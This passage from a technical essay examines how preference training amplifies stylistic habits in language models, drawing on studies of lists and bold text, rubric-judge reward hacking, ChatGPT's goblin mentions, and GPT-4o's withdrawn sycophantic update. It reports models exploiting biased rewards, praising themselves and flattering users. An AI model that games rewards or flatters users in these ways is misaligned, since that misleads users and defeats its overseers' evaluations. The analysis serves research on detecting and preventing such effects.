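The penalty at β = 0.1 is too weak to stop the policy from switching to lists. A policy that always used lists, and otherwise wrote as before, would be at a KL distance of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, from its starting point. The penalty would subtract 0.16 points of reward, while the average score would rise by 0.4 points, since 80% of the answers gain 0.5. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, the usual form of the penalty applies when a policy writes text that the starting policy would rarely have written. It does not apply when the policy stops writing something that used to be common, so prose answers can disappear with little penalty.

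Best-of-n sampling gives a similar result without any training. If 20% of responses contain a list, the chance that none of 16 candidates has one is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so at least one has a list 97% of the time. If the candidates score equally on content, best-of-16 then returns a list, even if the reward model's bonus for lists is only 0.01.

### Why real training stops short

The assumption of equal content matters most for best-of-n. Suppose instead that content scores follow the same normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 point, whether or not the answer has a list. Best-of-16 would then return a list just over a third of the time, because a plain answer with better content often wins. The KL optimum would still use lists in 97% of answers at β = 0.1, because content varies equally in both kinds of answer. But it would also raise the average content score by ten standard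 deviations. Most real policies can add a list, but none can improve their content that much.

The example also gives every list the same bonus. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, found that one reward model adds less to the score for formatting when an answer already has plenty. They deleted formatting from policies' answers, which averaged about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers each. Deleting only the headers and bold text lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and deleting only the list markers lowered it by 0.03. Deleting both lowered it by 0.49, so either kind alone was enough to earn most of the reward that the two earned together.

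Training also usually ends before the policy reaches the optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took policies with 1.7 billion parameters, changed how much the reward model paid for certain features, and trained for another 200 steps with β = 0.005. For a small change in reward, the theory predicts

change in a feature ≈ (1/β) × covariance of the feature with the change in reward

The covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together among answers to the same prompt. At the optimum, the multiplier would be 200, but the measured values for headers and bold text, list markers, and length were between 41 and 49, so the policies had moved only about a fifth to a quarter of the predicted distance.

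More training did not close the gap. In runs of 400 steps, the response to a higher reward for formatting leveled off. Cutting the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.0025 less than doubled the final response, when it should have quadrupled it. A stronger penalty therefore limited the final increase in formatting, but during the first 30 steps formatting rose at about the same speed at all three values of β tested.

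Some developers keep this stage short. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, leaves training against a reward model until last so that the policy has less time to exploit the reward model. Stopping early matters because the penalty is often very weak. *ARMOR* gives DeepSeek-R1's β as 0.001. On the example's reward scale, the optimal policy for that β would use lists in practically every answer.

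The formula also assumes that a policy can represent any probability distribution, which a real network cannot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when rewards are pass-or-fail and β is small, a policy with this limit may collapse onto a few successful outputs. So real training can fall short of the optimum and still produce less varied outputs than the optimum would.

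### Why style can move before content

Training can reinforce only what the policy writes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show what this implies for any trait that an answer either has or lacks. When training is gentle, the change in the trait's share is approximately

p × (1 − p) × gap / β

Here p is the starting share of answers with the trait, and the gap is their average reward minus that of answers without it. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 1, the formula estimates that a trait in 20% of answers gains about 8 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 9. A trait in half the answers gains 12.5 points, and one in 1% of answers gains only half a point. Lists, headings and stock openings already appear in many answers, so the same gap raises their share by more. A rare insight may receive the same extra reward, but training has very few examples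 of it to reinforce.

A stylistic change also raises the score on many prompts. Adding a list can help on questions about exercise, taxes and car repair, while learning one fact about taxes helps on only a few. Updates from different prompts therefore reinforce the same formatting much more often than they reinforce any particular fact.

The gap in the formula includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany the trait. If answers with lists also tend to have content that scores 0.5 points higher, lists spread as much as they would with a 0.5-point bonus, even if the reward model gives nothing for the list itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results show that these accompanying features matter. Their covariance formula accounted for 82% of the changes in formatting and length, while a forecast based on the effect of deleting each feature accounted for 50%. Most of the difference between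 the two came from length.

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked inside a model for signs that changing style is an easy way to fit preference data. They kept Gemma 2 fixed and used preference pairs from UltraFeedback to train a small add-on that adjusts the model's internal features. The share of active features related to style rose by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model, while the share related to concepts such as honesty and safety fell by about half. Switching off the add-on's changes to style features raised the 2B model's training loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to the honesty and safety features raised it only to 2.63. The add-on also reduced the 9B model's accuracy on grade-school math from 76% to zero, so it does not represent ordinary training well.

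Models can also learn formatting first when the reward depends on a checkable answer. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), much of the early gain on math problems came from adopting the required output format, and the internal features that grew with the reward mostly concerned line breaks, Markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Because the task required that format, learning it early does not suggest that the reward was biased.

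### Llama 3 policies trained on biased reward models

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy picks up preferences they had planted in reward models with a few hundred extra training pairs. In one experiment, they used offline DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on the best and worst of its own five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, as scored by a reward model. They did this with four reward models: a baseline trained on data without the patterns, and versions biased toward bold text, lists or both. On the AlpacaEval questions, all four policies used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, which already used both heavily.

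The increase under the baseline reward model is surprising, because that model had shown at most a weak preference for either pattern in the deletion test. A likely reason is that the formatted answers in the policy's own samples were also better or longer, so they would have scored higher on average even if the reward model gave no bonus for formatting. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Because the Instruct model left little room for growth, another experiment started from a version of Llama 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The reward model favored both bold text and lists. Offline DPO used answers to all 60,000 prompts at once. Iterative DPO used three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with new answers from the updated policy in each round. PPO sampled new answers throughout training. The table also includes two policies that other teams trained from the same starting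 model, using reward models trained without the planted pairs.

| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| RLHFlow's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% |
| OpenRLHF's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% |

Under iterative DPO, the share of answers containing bold text rose from about one in 270 to more than one in four. Coding accuracy barely changed, from 63.4% before training to 62.8–64.0% after the three runs. The policies improved on AlpacaEval, even after correction for length, but its judge is a version of GPT-4, which also rates formatted answers higher.

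The two outside policies show that large increases can occur without a planted bias. RLHFlow's policy used bold text more often than any of Zhang and colleagues' policies, but its reward model was trained on more preference data, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the stronger effect of the online methods, iterative DPO and PPO, to their continual sampling of new answers. This matters for bold text because it was rare at the start. If each answer had a 0.4% chance of containing it, only about 2% of prompts would have at least one bold answer among five, so offline DPO had few bold answers to label as chosen. After the first round of iterative DPO, the policy used the formatting patterns about as much as the offline policy did at the end. If 4.2% of its answers contained bold text, about 19% of prompts would have at least one bold answer in the next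 round. Lists gained less from new sampling because they were already common at the start, when about 79% of prompts would have had answers both with and without lists among the five.

Besides using new samples, iterative DPO measured its KL penalty from the updated policy in each round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, k such rounds have the same effect as dividing β by k. In the worked example with β = 1, three rounds would raise the share of lists from 20% to 29%, 40% and then 53%. PPO kept one reference model but had an initial β of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Its advantage over offline DPO on lists was only about 2 points, which could easily be chance on a test of about 800 questions. The evidence that online training amplifies style more than offline training is strong for bold text,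 but for lists it rests on iterative DPO alone.

Best-of-n had a milder effect. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and the reward model biased toward both patterns, increasing n raised the share of selected answers with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. If the candidates had been equal in content, the share with lists would have approached 100%. Differences in content evidently decided many selections, and for some prompts the candidates may all have had lists or all have lacked them.

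### An LLM judge with a planted bias

The judge in rubric-based training can also have style preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, an environment where the researchers know the bias because they add it themselves. One judge grades an answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds that feature. The researchers then use GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the total reward.

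The experiments tested four biases on VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset, and HealthBench, a set of medical questions. The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded kind or reassuring closings, the self-praise bias rewarded claims that the answer was good, and the format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure.

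The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the planted bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and at least a set share of the top-scoring answers had the feature. With a bonus of 0.5, a rise of 0.1 means about one answer in five has the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Step at which exploitation began | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio in first 60 steps |
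|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In the remaining two runs (tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench), the policy never exploited the bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the behavior was too rare in those settings for the policy to discover in time.

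The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common among successful ones. On each dataset, exploitation began later in runs with a lower ratio, which fits the idea that a feature spreads sooner when it accompanies good answers. This evidence is only suggestive, because with three runs per dataset, the predicted order would appear on both datasets by chance one time in 36.

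The format bias was also the slowest to grow once exploitation had begun. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed how fast the structure spread. This is an exception to the idea that style is easy to vary, but the structure was stricter than ordinary formatting, and the researchers deliberately did not count plain numbered or bulleted lists.

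Policies that exploited a planted bias became worse at following instructions. On IFBench, a test of instruction-following, the policy trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias scored 33.3%, while the three that exploited one scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. Self-praise lowered scores the most on both datasets.

The dating method requires knowing the hidden bonus, which developers wouldn't know with a naturally biased judge. The researchers therefore built an agent that sees only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares answers from early and late in training, suggests a shortcut the model may have learned, counts how often it appears, and searches the steps in between for when it began. The best version placed the start within the reference range in four of the six runs and was five or six steps early in the other two. Monitors that looked at sampled steps one at a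 time missed exploitation in three runs. But all six runs contained exploitation, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### Training without a planted bias

Zhang and colleagues' experiments and CHERRL show that a biased reward can cause a writing habit, but they don't measure how often this happens in practice. Both use small policies, of 8 and 4 billion parameters, and CHERRL gives a fixed bonus as large as half the rubric's full scale.

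In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on reward models without planted biases. They called a reward gain unearned when it exceeded the gain in a stronger reference score, and measured how much of the unearned gain disappeared when they removed formatting. With a Qwen-based policy and reward model, formatting's share of the unearned gain was −20% at step 100 and 35% at step 600. The negative share means that formatting initially raised the reference score more than it raised the reward. With a Llama-based reward model, formatting's share was at most 4% at step 600, and best-of-n showed no such effect with any combination of policy and reward model. The reference score came from two Skywork-V2 models, which may also reward formatting, so the method could count some gains from unjustified formatting as earned.

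Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did a similar check with ordinary rubric judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. The main policy had 7 billion parameters, and the rise was about as large for policies with 14 and 32 billion. With the stronger judge GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

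Most of those errors concerned content, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a criterion. But rubrics can also encourage a style even when the judge applies them well. Shan and Shao report that 90% of the rubric weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' study rewarded things an answer should include. Training raised the completeness score by 1.07 points and lowered the conciseness score by 2.91. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78%. Some criteria rewarded advice to consult a healthcare provider, which a model can satisfy by adding the same stock sentence to every answer.

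## What has been traced in released assistants

Developers rarely explain how a released assistant acquired a writing habit. The most detailed explanation so far is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which traces ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to one of the rewards used in its training.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first noticed the habit in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates.

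The words became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT users could choose a personality at the time, and the "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of the word as a response without that personality.

Some of this came from the Nerdy system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's message. The prompt called for playful language and described the world as complex and strange. But the mentions had also increased from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected training was amplifying them.

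OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

That figure counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the bonus or how often the bonus decided between two answers. It could come from as few as 21 datasets, with 16 showing the preference. A reward model with no such preference would reach 16 of 21 only about 1% of the time, so the preference is probably real.

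It is less clear whether the reward favored goblins themselves or the playfulness that came with them. The reward was meant to encourage playfulness, and an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful than one that doesn't. OpenAI compared different answers to the same task, not versions of one answer that differed only in the goblin. Replacing each goblin with an equally playful image and scoring the answer again would have shown whether the goblin itself raised the score.

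OpenAI refers only to a "reward signal" and does not describe the grader that produced it. The grader could have been a reward model trained on preference pairs, or an LLM judge given a description of the Nerdy personality. If it was a judge, the bias may have come from how the judge applied that description rather than from human raters preferring responses that mentioned goblins.

### How the goblins spread and returned

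The Nerdy reward applied only when a training prompt included the Nerdy personality, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins also rose during training without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. For example, the rate might rise tenfold in both conditions, from 1 in 1,000 answers to 1 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 without it. Most mentions would still be in Nerdy answers, but users who had never chosen that personality would see ten times as many as before.

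The same network answers in both settings, so an update that makes a phrase more likely in one can make it more likely in the other. Supervised fine-tuning can then strengthen the effect, because developers reuse some of a model's answers as training examples. If those answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them by imitation, whether or not the reward still favors them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

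OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward from training and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option.

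OpenAI gave Codex an instruction not to talk about these creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

The return of goblins in GPT-5.5 shows that withdrawing a system prompt does not remove a habit that training has already spread. It does not test the other two fixes, removing the reward and filtering the data, because GPT-5.5 began training without them. OpenAI's account gives no figures for a model trained after both changes. Even if such a model never mentioned goblins, it would be hard to tell how much each fix had helped.

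### Overused words

Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became known as signs of AI writing soon after chatbots spread. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by comparing Llama 3.2 3B Base with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, the version that Meta trained further to act as an assistant. They cut 9,853 abstracts of medical papers in half and had each model continue the first half. The abstracts dated from 2020, before chatbots could have influenced them.

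The table shows how often five words appeared per million words of output.

| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Juzek and Ward report that "nuanced" rose by over 8,300%, but the Base model's rate of 0.6 per million is only about one occurrence in everything it wrote, so the exact percentage means little. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the Instruct model stayed on topic better.

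The evidence for the overall pattern is much stronger. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base did, and 813 of them were also more common in Instruct's continuations than in the real second halves of the abstracts. The 814 words included 28 of 32 words that earlier studies had identified as typical of AI writing.

To find out whether human feedback could be responsible, Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer texts with more of these words. They had Llama Instruct write up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any with notorious words such as "realm", scored the rest by how many of the newly identified words they contained, and chose 30 pairs of similar length with the widest gaps in score. They recruited 400 people from countries in Africa and Southeast Asia, since AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded nearly half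 of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants preferred the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published result compares the 52.4% with zero when it should be compared with 50%. The same output implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point excess over 50% is only 1.5 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

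The preference also depended on the word. Versions with "nuanced" won 46.6% of the time, while the high-scoring versions in the other pairs won 54.5%. Juzek and Ward suggest that participants may have noticed "nuanced" and disliked it, as people have come to dislike "delve".

Even if the preference is real, it seems too weak to explain the change by itself. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 52.4% win rate corresponds to a bonus of about 0.1 points. With β at 0.1, the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO, fully optimized training would multiply the odds of a feature with that bonus by 2.6, but the verb "underscore" became 29 times as common. The words may also accompany better answers, as the keyword "AI" did in Hahm and colleagues' experiment, or the change may have come from another part of training.

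Comparing Llama Base with Llama Instruct can't settle whether learning from preferences causes word overuse, because the two also differ in instruction tuning, tool use and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other stages is known to cause overuse, but they did not compare the model immediately before and after the preference stage. That stage involved DPO, so even a firmer result would be more direct evidence about the preference data than about a reward model.

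### Grammar

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found a similar gap in grammar between base models and assistants. Llama base models used several grammatical features at rates close to those in human writing, while instruction-tuned models wrote in a dense, noun-heavy style. GPT-4o used the passive voice without a named agent about half as often as people did.

The models in that study continued 500-word passages by human writers, according to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025). The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "promoting growth", two to five times as often as people. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as human writers did. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that base models also matched human style better on a separate benchmark in English and Czech, but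 it found no single "AI language" shared by all models.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) measured how varied the grammar and vocabulary of machine-written news were. News written by newer instruction-tuned models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was less varied than news written by base models trained before 2023, especially in vocabulary. The variety of human news writing had stayed stable. Because the newer models were also the tuned ones, the comparison can't separate the effect of tuning from that of newer training data.

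Assistants also edit other people's writing toward their own style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised essays written by people. The revisions had 57–90% more adjectives and 40–60% fewer pronouns than the drafts. Even when asked for only minimal edits, the models removed 31–56% of the pronouns. People revising the same kind of essay typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

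None of these studies tested a reward model, and their comparisons cover everything that happens after pretraining.

### Em dashes and Markdown

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured punctuation and formatting in twelve assistants in February and March 2026. Each assistant wrote 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, first without further instructions and then with a request for flowing prose and no Markdown. The table gives figures per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

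| Model | Em dashes | Em dashes when asked for plain prose | Markdown features by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |

Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Even GPT-4.1 stayed within that range, but it differs from the human writers in how consistently it uses them. When Freeburg told it not to use em dashes, it still used 3.86 per 1,000 words.

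Freeburg proposes that em dashes are a remnant of Markdown. Language models are trained on a great deal of text in which dashes mark boundaries, and in this account the em dash survives requests for plain prose because it is also ordinary punctuation. Across the twelve models, the rates of em dashes and Markdown features correlate at about 0.57, which gives the idea some support. But Claude Opus 4.6 used many em dashes and little Markdown, and Llama 3.1 8B used some Markdown and no em dashes. Freeburg also discusses an alternative from the writer Sean Goedecke, that models learned to use em dashes from digitized books of the 19th century, when em dashes were most popular.

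On either account, the habit begins in pretraining, and later training can strengthen or weaken it. In the one direct comparison, later training weakened it. Llama 3.1 8B Base produced four em dashes and 28 Markdown features in about 8,200 words, while the Instruct version produced no em dashes and five Markdown features in about 9,200. The counts are small, but they contradict the idea that assistant training always makes a model's writing more formatted.

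Freeburg attributes the differences between companies to RLHF but uses the term for everything done after pretraining. Some of the differences may be deliberate. Freeburg cites a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes in response to user preference. The fall in em dashes from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4 would fit a later decision to reduce their use.

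Other habits also change between releases. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) followed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models over about a year, and has since been updated with newer models. For 500 real prompts, an LLM judge compared each model's answer with GPT-4o's and picked the one with more of a given trait. Use of bold and italics differed notably both between and within the three families, while the models became more alike in how much they praised the user. ChatGPT's style was the least stable of the three. This method can show when a trait changed, but it can't identify which training change was responsible, because each release combines many.

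### Emotion in summaries

Comparing a model immediately before and after preference training is a cleaner way to study the training's effects. In August 2026, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues did this with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*. They took versions already fine-tuned on example summaries and trained them further with PPO or DPO to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. A classifier then rated how positive or negative each summary was. If the variance of these ratings falls, the summaries have become more alike in emotional tone, usually because more of them are neutral.

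| Training | β | Variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 0.210 | – |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |

The variance fell in all six runs. Krasitskii and colleagues report drops of 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, although their figures cover a wider range for both. Three annotators who compared 50 pairs also found the trained model's summaries more neutral than the starting model's.

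Krasitskii and colleagues blame the KL penalty more than the reward model. They argue that the penalty suppresses rare, emotional words, and they found that relaxing it on such words raised the variance from 0.121 to as much as 0.167. That agrees with the rest of their results, in which a stronger penalty preserved less emotion. But the starting model's summaries were the most emotional, so a stronger penalty for leaving that model should have preserved more emotion. The finding doesn't explain why the penalty would instead remove words that the starting model used.

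Their main statistic supports the argument less than they suggest. They write that the KL penalty accounts for about 82% of the negative influence on emotional words, but in their table the positive and negative shares add up to 100% separately for each part of the training objective. The figure therefore means that about 82% of the penalty's own influence was negative, compared with 58% of the reward model's. The table doesn't show which of the two had the larger effect overall.

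The paper also reports that flattening was worse in Finnish and Hungarian than in English. However, the trained models' summaries varied more in Finnish (0.163) and Hungarian (0.175) than in English (0.121), and the drop can't be calculated without a starting value for each language.

Preference training probably flattened the emotional tone of these summaries, since both algorithms had that effect on the same starting models. Nobody scored pairs of summaries that differed only in emotional language, so whether the reward model favored neutral wording remains untested. Some flattening may be an improvement, particularly in news summaries.

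### The Llama 4 Maverick that voters saw

When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

LMArena responded to complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta told The Verge that the model was optimized for chat and that the company tests different versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

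Findeis and colleagues gave the downloadable Maverick the same prompts as the experimental version and had an LLM judge compare the two versions' responses. They scored each trait as the share of pairs in which the judge picked the experimental version as having more of it, minus the share in which it picked the downloadable version.

| Trait | Experimental version compared with public version |
|---|---|
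| More verbose | +0.97 |
| More bold and italics | +0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | +0.95 |
| More personal pronouns | +0.94 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |

A score of 0.97 means that the experimental version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. Findeis and colleagues applied the same measure to 10,000 earlier Arena conversations to see which traits correlated with voters' choices. More structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16. Meta's experimental model thus almost always showed traits that voters had favored only slightly.

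The effect on its ranking is harder to measure. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version ranked second on LMArena, or fifth with style control, which adjusts for length and Markdown. The standard version later entered at 32nd, so length and Markdown account for only a small part of the gap. The rest could come from enthusiasm, emojis and other traits that style control doesn't cover, or from better answers. Small differences in score can also move a model many places.

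Meta has described Maverick's training in general terms, as light fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning, then light DPO. It has not said how the experimental version differed. The style could have come from a reward model trained on Arena-style votes, DPO on such votes, a set of chatty example answers, or a system prompt. The episode is good evidence that a developer can aim for a style that voters like, but it doesn't show how Meta did it.

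### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more flattering and agreeable. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the change on too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

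The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

Changing the weight given to each reward signal can reverse a preference even if every grader stays the same. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.4 points for flattery and the user-feedback signal adds 0.6. Flattery then lowers an answer's score by 0.2 points if the primary signal counts for 80% of the total, but raises it by 0.1 if the two signals count equally. Testing each reward model separately would not reveal the reversal, because neither model changed.

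OpenAI offered this as an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI wrote only that each may have contributed. It published no reward scores for flattering and plain answers, and restoring the previous model undid all the changes at once.

Much of the trouble also went beyond style to the content of the answers. OpenAI said the model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

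Users in a small trial liked the new version, and it did well in OpenAI's automated tests. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which was not on their list of things to check. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

### Separating the reward model from other causes

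**Demonstration data.** OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal answers written by people or by existing models before reinforcement learning. The assistant can pick up habits from those answers with no reward involved. This possibility is the main weakness of every comparison between a base model and an assistant, including Juzek and Ward's. But demonstrations don't always add formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, bold text was still rare after fine-tuning and spread only with preference training.

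**Text from other models.** Meta trained Maverick partly to imitate the outputs of a larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, so some of its habits may come from Behemoth. Imitation can't easily explain why the two versions of Maverick differed, assuming they shared the same pretraining. GPT-5.5 learned from text produced by OpenAI's own models. That text contained a habit that a reward had already strengthened, so both imitation and reward were involved.

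**System prompts.** Instructions can produce or hide a style, so the formatting people see in an app is weak evidence about the reward model behind it. Freeburg's request for plain prose removed all Markdown from the output of eleven of the twelve assistants and nearly all of it from the other. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by changing the system prompt, the night before the rollback. Freeburg sent no system prompt, so such instructions are unlikely to explain the differences in em dashes.

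Companies often want a particular style and may deliberately use a reward to produce it. OpenAI wanted the Nerdy personality to be playful but did not want it to mention goblins, so only the goblin mentions count as a side effect. An outsider who doesn't know what a developer intended can't tell whether a style is a successful product decision or the result of a biased reward.

To trace a habit to a reward model, researchers would need that model's scores for pairs of answers that differ only in the habit. They would also need to see the habit grow when an already fine-tuned model is trained on that reward. The most convincing evidence would come from a second training run with the same data, prompts and settings but with the preference removed from the reward. If the habit grew only in the first run, demonstrations and system prompts could not explain the difference.

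| Case | Reward scores on matched answers | Measured across the preference stage alone | Retrained without the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in ChatGPT | Same task, different answers | Yes | No result published |
| Overused words in Llama 3.2 | No, human ratings only | No | No |
| Em dashes | No | No | No |
| Emotion in summaries | No | Yes | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No | No | No |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | None published | No | No, whole update withdrawn |

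Only OpenAI can run the missing tests on ChatGPT, but outsiders could run them on an open model whose developers publish its preference data, its reward model and a checkpoint from before preference training. Juzek and Ward name OLMo, an open family of models, as a good candidate for further work on vocabulary.

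## Ways to remove a style preference and what they cost

When a reward exists only to encourage a style, developers can drop it, as OpenAI did with the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins. If a reward model also judges content, developers have to keep it and remove only the style preference. They can retrain the model on different data or with a different loss, or correct the scores of a finished model.

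### Deleting formatted examples

Training on UltraFeedback pairs had given a reward model strong preferences for bold text and lists. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair in which either answer contained bold text or a list, then retrained the model. The retrained model picked the bold version 49% of the time and the list version 52.5%, so both preferences were essentially gone. But the deletion removed 57% of the pairs, leaving about 31,000, and accuracy fell in all four RewardBench categories, by 3.7 to 7.6 points.

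They attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. This is likely, but they don't report training a comparison model on a random 43% of the pairs, so some of the loss could have come from removing formatted answers in particular. A filter might waste less data by keeping pairs in which the answers have similar amounts of formatting, since those pairs give the reward model little reason to favor formatting.

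### Giving style its own score

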